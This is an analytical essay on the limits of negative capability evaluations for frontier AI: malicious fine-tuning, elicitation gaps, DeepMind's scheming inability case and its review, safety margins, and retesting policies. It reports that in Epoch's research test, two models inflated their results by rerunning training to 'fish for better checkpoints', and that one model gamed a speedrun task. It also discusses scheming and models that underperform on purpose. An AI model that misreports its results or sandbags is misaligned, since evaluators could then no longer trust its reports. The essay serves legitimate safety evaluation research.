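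OpenAI's decision also relied on a comparison with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. The researchers hadn't given the other models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do for a malicious user, which strengthens the case that the added risk was small. But the comparison doesn't show that the total risk is small, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High capability even if each one adds only a little. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

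Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Both *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) now treat such tests as necessary for judging the worst case. Under the framework, developers should also consider the full range of modified versions that others might produce, including models that people have merged, compressed or used to train new ones. OpenAI's study examined further training of one model, in two subjects.

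## Can failed tests show that an AI system lacks a capability?

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because its own attempts to make the model dangerous had failed. Many safety arguments rely on failures like this. If a model can't cause some harm, its developer doesn't have to show that the model would refuse to cause it or that anyone would notice in time. But a failed attempt only shows that one method didn't work, while a security proof covers every method allowed by its adversary model.

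### Every method, or only the ones somebody tried

A capability claim aims at the same coverage as a proof. It states that the AI model's score stays below some threshold for every method that the elicitation model permits. Testers can try only a few of those methods, so what they know is

best score among the methods tried ≤ best score among all permitted methods.

They measure the left side, but the claim is about the right side, and nothing in the results limits the gap between them.

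The claim can therefore fail inside its own elicitation model when someone finds a better method that the rules already allowed. For example, anyone allowed to write prompts could have added the sentence that raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with Naptime. The claim can also fail outside its elicitation model, as it might if a well-funded start-up retrained gpt-oss with more resources than OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

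In cryptography, a successful attack inside the formal adversary model means that the proof contains an error or an assumption is false, and someone can find the fault. An AI evaluation, however, can miss a capability even if the testers made no mistakes.

Security proofs differ less from failed tests than they seem to, because their conclusions depend on assumptions. For example, the CBC-MAC theorem supports trust in CBC-MAC with AES only if AES is secure, and people believe it is because attacks on it have failed for many years. As evidence, a capability evaluation is more like the cryptanalysis of AES than like a proof. But a model can't build up such a long record if its developer replaces it within months.

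### What ten failures show

Suppose a model tries a task ten times and fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of tests, so ten failures can't confidently rule out that success rate. For larger numbers of attempts, n, the upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n. The table also gives the cost at $10 an attempt, about what AISI paid for its long runs. The table's other figure is the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once if the true rate were at the limit.

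| Failures in a row | Upper limit on success rate | Cost of the test | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $100 | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | $300 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | $1,000 | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | $3,000 | 63% |

Even 300 failures in a row are not very comforting if the attacker can retry cheaply, and that row covers only a single task.

The calculation is also optimistic, because attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, ten attempts provide no more evidence than one, and the upper limit after one failure is 95%.

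More importantly, p is the success rate under one setup. The same model has a different p with a different prompt or a debugger, and failures under the old setup, however many, put no limit on the new p. A tester with money for 300 attempts may learn more by dividing them among several quite different methods, even though the limit for each method will be looser.

Finally, a recorded failure is evidence of a missing capability only if the system actually failed the task. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public ranking in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on some airline customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, which scored only about half of its runs and stored the rest as failures. Liu graded the missing half under the benchmark's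 own rule, without rerunning either agent, and the overall gap disappeared. In another case, a program misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. A safety tester who expects a model to fail may not look very hard for such faults.

### Lower bounds only?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the AI risk non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against relying on evaluations for safety because a failure shows less than a success. A model that completes a task is clearly able to do it, which sets a lower bound on its capabilities. If a model fails, someone may still get it to succeed with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. They point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of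 a model.

Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with Naptime. They also raise the subtler problem that a model may have some of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the others from material in its prompt. Such a model could look safe because it narrowly fails a separate test of each skill, yet learn enough during the full task to complete it.

Barnett and Thiergart call this limitation fundamental, at least while people measure ability by observing behaviour. The more than 100 contributors from 13 countries who drew up research priorities in Singapore in 2026 are a little more hopeful, and treat it as a research problem. They accept that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability. Testers can already reduce the underestimate by removing a model's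 refusals, giving it tools or making small changes to its parameters, but the contributors conclude that established methods still can't give high confidence about the worst case.

Barnett and Thiergart are right as a point of logic, but they go further when they write that a failed evaluation "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of incapacity. Whether it does depends on how hard the testers tried and how badly the model failed. Hardly anyone would hesitate to say that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is unable to plan a cyberattack, even though nobody can prove it.

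### A test team as a stand-in for the attacker

Failed tests can still be good evidence when the danger comes from people misusing a model. In those cases, the developer only needs to know what likely users could get the model to do, not the most it could ever do. The developer can estimate this by hiring a team that is better than those users at drawing out the model's capabilities. If the team fails, weaker users will probably fail too.

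Suppose a developer is worried about terrorists who act alone, and hires 100 skilled contractors to work on the problem full time. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and most are probably more skilled. The terrorists may benefit from new scaffolds and training methods that other people publish, but the contractors can read the same publications. The developer then has to compare the two groups' labour and skill, which are much easier to estimate than the limits of a neural network.

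This reasoning holds only if the deployment stays fixed during the period the test covers. A developer that hosts its model and keeps the parameters secure can repeat the test as methods improve. For an open-weight model, the test team would have to match the efforts of everyone who will ever work on machine learning, which no team can do.

Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. They agree that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that testers probably can outperform amateurs. Testers can gain an advantage if they are given something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart are much less confident that testers can outperform governments, because information about what governments can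 do is classified. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real test teams are good enough, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that these teams were missing important threats.

A stronger team can also lose to a large number of weaker ones. To take invented numbers, suppose a test team has a 50% chance of finding a method that works, while each of 1,000 amateur groups has a chance of only 0.1%. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

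1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The test team is 500 times better than any single group, but it is still more likely to miss the method than all the groups combined. A developer should compare its team with the whole population of likely attackers, taking into account how varied their ideas are.

### DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A stand-in for human users helps little if the danger comes from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model with aims of its own might use abilities that its testers never found. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

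The argument's first premise is that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Situational awareness means that the model knows what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Lacking either one would be enough to rule out such harm.

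Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the argument's clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, which is more than most developers offer. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

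The reviewers' most important objection is that DeepMind mainly tested the language model, whereas a company that uses the model internally adds prompts, tools, memory and a scaffold. They listed eleven components of such a system, including the people who supervise it, and found that the tests covered only one.

This matters especially for situational awareness. In a test, the model may have to work out where it is running and what restrictions apply. In real use, some of that information may already be in its instructions, retrieved documents or notes from an earlier session. Most of the tests lasted a single session, so they would miss knowledge that builds up over time. The scaffold could also provide some of the stealth. The reviewers recommend either testing the whole agent as people will use it or narrowing the claim to what DeepMind tested.

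This criticism of the claim's scope is convincing, but it is much weaker as evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the review analysed documents and didn't measure what the model could do with more tools or memory. Monitors and human reviewers elsewhere in the system may also make harm harder to cause. DeepMind had anticipated part of the objection. It acknowledged that later scaffolds might improve the results, that the model might have underperformed on purpose, and that the tests might be too hard or too specific to represent real sabotage. It expected the argument to hold only for immediate successors within four months.

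Barrett and colleagues also counted the eleven awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them were variations on one situation, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. A model that understands its situation could still fail these tests by giving up early or handling tools badly. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Overall, they judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on these particular tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

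Another objection is that the argument's first step, that severe harm requires stealth, may be false, and no capability test can check it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The other main example the reviewers give is weaker, because Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost more than $460 million in 2012, less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

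Barrett and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests alone could ever be enough for a system with such high stakes. Safety-critical industries typically aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of 3/n, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. DeepMind describes the model in its abstract as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the main claim in its diagram is stronger, that the model "could not" cause it. Whether the argument is good enough depends on its purpose, and Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research.

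### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a more recent negative result. The test was whether a model could make a machine learning discovery comparable to one that human researchers had recently made, a training method called SDPO (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026). Reinforcement learning usually gives a model only a single score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, to teach the model what went wrong.

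Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU computing and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But Sol's method made training much slower. After correcting for this and excluding gains that didn't come from the method, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Even that seems to have come from already published techniques. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

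Both models reported inflated results after repeating almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts contained reasoning that this would make the results look better than they were, and Fable 5's included the statement that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An evaluator who accepted the write-ups would have overestimated both models, so tests of research ability can overstate capability as well as understate it.

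In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks two questions about any evaluation: what did the testers measure, and what claims does that support? Epoch measured how close two models came to matching one human discovery, SDPO, with a fixed amount of computing in one setup. This supports the claim that neither model matched SDPO under those conditions. It puts no firm limit on what they could do with ten times the computing, a different scaffold or a person choosing among their ideas. The result is also weak evidence of how often they would succeed. If each model's project counts as one attempt, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 95%. The low partial scores are more informative, since they show that neither model came close.

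The comparison is also demanding because SDPO is an idea that worked. A human researcher with the same budget and instructions might well have failed to match it.

A result on one kind of research doesn't carry over to all AI research. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes the narrower problem of training a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. According to the title, Fable reached the state of the art there, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. The task had a precise goal and a way for the model to measure its progress, both of which are harder to establish in a search for a new idea.

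Epoch's follow-up tests are the most useful part of the study for judging whether the models lacked the capability. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result. Besides lacking good ideas, the models therefore had trouble carrying out an existing one.

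### When is incapacity well supported?

A good way to test an explanation for a model's failure is to give the model what it seems to lack. Epoch AI did this with Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which an expert achieved 20 of 21 objectives. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly when they had to learn from their own notes over ten games. Epoch then gave them a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model, but remained far below the expert.

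That is fairly strong evidence that these models couldn't play the game at an expert's level, at least with the kinds of help people then knew how to give. The remaining gap was much larger than the gain from a very generous hint. As a rough rule, a claim of incapacity is well supported if

measured score + largest plausible gain from better elicitation < threshold.

Nobody can prove what the largest plausible gain is, so testers have to estimate it from the gains other methods have produced on similar tasks.

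A score far below perfect doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a capability. GPT-4 Turbo first scored far below perfect on Meta's tests, but this was mostly because of the test format, and Naptime closed the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score is better evidence of a real limit because it hardly changed when the testers removed the same obstacle.

Failed tests are also stronger evidence when there is a separate reason to expect the model to lack the ability, such as developers having removed the subject from its training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. This applies mainly to factual knowledge.

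Agreement between different methods adds support too, provided they don't all share the same flaw. Models could easily have failed DeepMind's nine similar awareness tests for one irrelevant reason. The evidence on AI research comes from more varied methods. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet. It attributes the agents' difficulties to a lack of creativity and judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

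Together with the SDPO test, these results make it fairly likely that the models tested couldn't reliably do a good human machine learning researcher's job without help. A weakness of all these tests is that outside organisations ran them without access to the developers' unreleased models or training methods. The conclusion may also soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

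## How can a capability claim be stated and kept up to date?

Even a careful negative result becomes misleading if people apply it to untested setups or keep citing it after better tools appear. Testers can prevent some of this by recording the test conditions. Developers also need a safety margin and a plan for retesting.

### A curve instead of a score

AISI advised in July 2026 that people should always read cyber risk results together with the computing budget behind them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Scores on many tasks keep rising with the budget, so a report should give scores at several budgets to show whether they levelled off. If they didn't, the test is a poor basis for claims about what someone with a larger budget could do.

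Suppose a developer writes, "Model M cannot break into a company network." A properly bounded version might read as follows, with all details invented:

> In March 2026 we tested the 2 March version of Model M, which we had trained to stop refusing. It had a command line, a debugger and a scaffold for taking notes. In 40 attempts on one simulated company network without defenders, it never completed the attack. On average it finished 4 of the 30 steps with 5 million tokens, 7 with 20 million and 10 with 80 million. We did not train it on hacking tasks or let an expert guide it. This claim covers anyone who uses up to 80 million tokens per attempt and does not train the model further. It expires on 1 September 2026, or when we release a new version.

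This gives the reader much more information. If all 40 attempts used the largest budget and were independent, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is about 7%. The model gained 1.5 steps each time the budget doubled, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate it would need about 13 more doublings, or roughly 10,000 times as many tokens, to average all 30 steps, though some attempts would succeed well before then. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but the original sentence didn't include the data to attempt one.

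The curve adds little cost, because testers can often work out from one long run how far the model had got at each smaller budget. The long runs are the expensive part. At AISI's average cost, 300 attempts at a single task with a billion tokens each would come to about $60,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but testing is probably too expensive at that rate for an independent tester with a hundred tasks and a new model every few weeks.

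Developers also have reasons to withhold some of the conditions, since a detailed account of the training or scaffold could help competitors or attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to remove such details from its public risk reports but requires it to disclose that each redaction exists.

### Which failures count?

A score also depends on how testers treat failures that have little to do with ability. Under guidelines METR published in 2024, testers first improve the model and its scaffold on practice tasks. They then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix.

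METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a crashed program, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to reduce such failures on the practice tasks, but any that occur on the test tasks count as failures.

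Some fixes help on one task but hurt on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. METR calls these cases trade-offs and lets testers either treat them as spurious or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

Sorting failures this way can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and 25 of its failures are spurious, 10 are trade-offs and 25 are real. Its raw score is 40%, but under METR's rules the testers would report 65%, or 75% if they also counted the trade-offs as successes.

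A developer that wants a low score has an incentive to classify failures as real rather than spurious. METR's rule of thumb is that a failure caused by the model's habits is spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct it. Testers also have to explain every failed run, so that a third party can check the explanations against the transcripts. Checking them takes a lot of reading, because a single run can fill millions of tokens.

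Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to beat the score. It doesn't expect testers to rule out every surprise, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find a large improvement within a week. When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way, and it described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

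### How large should a safety margin be?

A safety margin is the gap between the score at which a developer takes action and the score it considers dangerous. The gap has to cover the largest gain that better elicitation or further training could plausibly produce before the next test. If a developer considers 60% dangerous and thinks the model could gain 20 points in the six months before the next test, it should act at 40%.

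Points on one test can't be compared with points on another, which makes it hard to learn from past gains. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing used for training to get the same improvement. If a plain model trained with an amount of computing C scores f(C), and a new tool raises its score to s, then

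compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C, where f(C′) = s.

A tool has a gain of 5 if, for example, it raises a model's score from 40% to 50% and the model would need five times as much training to reach 50% without it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

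By that measure, Anthropic's first safety margin was thin. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model with six times the computing power became dangerous. A single enhancement with a gain of 5 would use up most of that buffer. Two would give a gain of 25 if their gains multiplied, but it isn't clear that they do. Eli and Joel tried to estimate for the risk organisation SaferAI how such gains grow over time, and called this one of the main open questions. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that researchers should run experiments directly on dangerous capabilities.

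Anthropic ran into the same difficulty. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls that it first reported in October 2024. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal.

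Compute-equivalent gain also has limits. The same tool can produce a 20-fold gain on one benchmark and almost none on another. And the most capable models have no larger model to compare with, so their estimates rely on extrapolation.

The measured gains described earlier don't support a single margin either. METR's improved scaffold added 8 points, while Naptime added 66. A 66-point margin below a danger level of 60% would require action even at a score of zero. A developer therefore has to estimate the margin separately for each kind of task, and the estimate will be least reliable for new kinds of task, where nobody has measured gains.

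### When do developers have to test again?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published frameworks that describe when they reassess their models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table below compares Anthropic's policy with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

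| | Routine assessment | What else prompts a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model | A later version whose new abilities could undermine the case for accepting its risks |
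| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before deployment and during development | A significant change in access, such as releasing the weights, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
| EU code, July 2025 | Every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes through further training, tools or test-time compute, or better evaluation methods |

The EU code is the clearest about changes around a model. A much better scaffold for a model that Anthropic has already released doesn't by itself require an immediate analysis, and the company can wait until its next risk report.

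Google and Anthropic used to have numerical triggers for repeating capability tests. In 2024, Google aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's rule that year was to retest after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Their current policies rely more on the companies' judgment. That makes sense if the numbers were arbitrary, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see when a test is overdue.

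Much can depend on that judgment in Google's framework, which sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google considers the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the company may move the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google counts all versions from the same foundational training run as one model, so a later checkpoint gets a full assessment only if Google finds that it has changed enough. That decision can matter. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower range only in a later checkpoint.

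Frequent testing can lead to rushed work. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving the elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid this. Outside reviews also take time. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic claimed that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but acknowledged that they might have stronger ones than it believes. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then, the next report could already have been nearly due.

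A capability claim can change quickly, as OpenAI's did for its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access".

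OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools before that confirmation, as soon as it could no longer rule out the capability. This is a sensible way to deal with an uncertain bound, but false alarms would waste a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The company also promised to revise its framework, though the 2025 version still appears to be current.

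### What the EU code requires

Developers who sign the EU code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for the most serious risks. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation abilities of the malicious users in the scenario they are testing, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have. The code mentions fine-tuning, prompts and test-time compute as ways to do this. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law.

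Signatories must also include a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. The code doesn't give a number, which is understandable because there is little evidence for one. In the report they submit on each model, signatories must describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, much like the expiry clause in the invented claim about Model M.

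A claim that a company used "state of the art" elicitation is hard to verify. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's elicitation was as good as the best attackers', and the best methods may be trade secrets.

### Do companies test their most capable versions?

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a 2025 essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies usually don't test an important kind of model, a version trained specifically for a dangerous task such as designing a new biological weapon. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and it was unclear from the public record whether it was doing so. One commenter recalled that in 2022, when colleagues were starting work on dangerous capability tests, everyone had agreed that the tests would eventually include fine-tuning.

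Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. That's true, but companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

None of the companies appears to have replied to the essay directly. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published a few months later, did what the essay asked, but only for an open-weight model and two subjects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation, which should at least make omissions easier to notice.

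Training a specialised version for every danger would take staff and computing that companies would rather use elsewhere. It would also create models more dangerous than the one they sell, which somebody could steal.

### How cryptography handles the same problem

Smart card manufacturers pay laboratories to attack their chips. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, the laboratories try side-channel and fault attacks and give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access it required. A card can pass even if an attack works, as long as the attack earns enough points. The certificate therefore states how capable an attacker the card should withstand. AI developers rarely state this as precisely.

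Laboratories also use a statistical test for leaks. They record the chip's power consumption many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, and calculate

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of recordings. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. If there is a real difference, t grows with the square root of the number of recordings. A chip that scores 1.5 after 10,000 recordings, and passes, would be expected to score about 4.7 after 100,000, and fail. As with AI models, a pass means little without the test budget.

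Certification can also miss flaws for a long time. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab recovered a secret key from a YubiKey, a device for logging in to websites, by measuring its electromagnetic radiation. The flaw was in a software library from the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, and had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. An attacker needs physical access to the device, and owners can't update the software on affected devices.

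Cipher designers can build in a margin more easily. AES-128 has ten rounds, and no known attack on more than seven is clearly faster than trying every key. The extra rounds protect against better attacks and make encryption only somewhat slower. AI developers can't add a margin this way, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for.

Cryptographers also publish their designs years before people depend on them. SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, had been under public scrutiny for about five years when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, before it was standardised. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. AI models rarely get such a long trial. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, but testing by a few outsiders with limited time is a poor substitute for scrutiny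 by an entire research field.

When an algorithm fails, there is often time to replace it. Researchers found a theoretical weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, but no one produced two different files with the same hash until 2017. Protocols such as TLS let two computers negotiate which algorithm to use, so operators can switch off a broken one. This flexibility also creates a risk, because old algorithms often remain available. In the Logjam attack of 2015, an attacker could make computers use a deliberately weakened form of Diffie-Hellman from the 1990s.

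A company can likewise restrict or replace an AI model after a bad test result, but only if it hosts the model itself.
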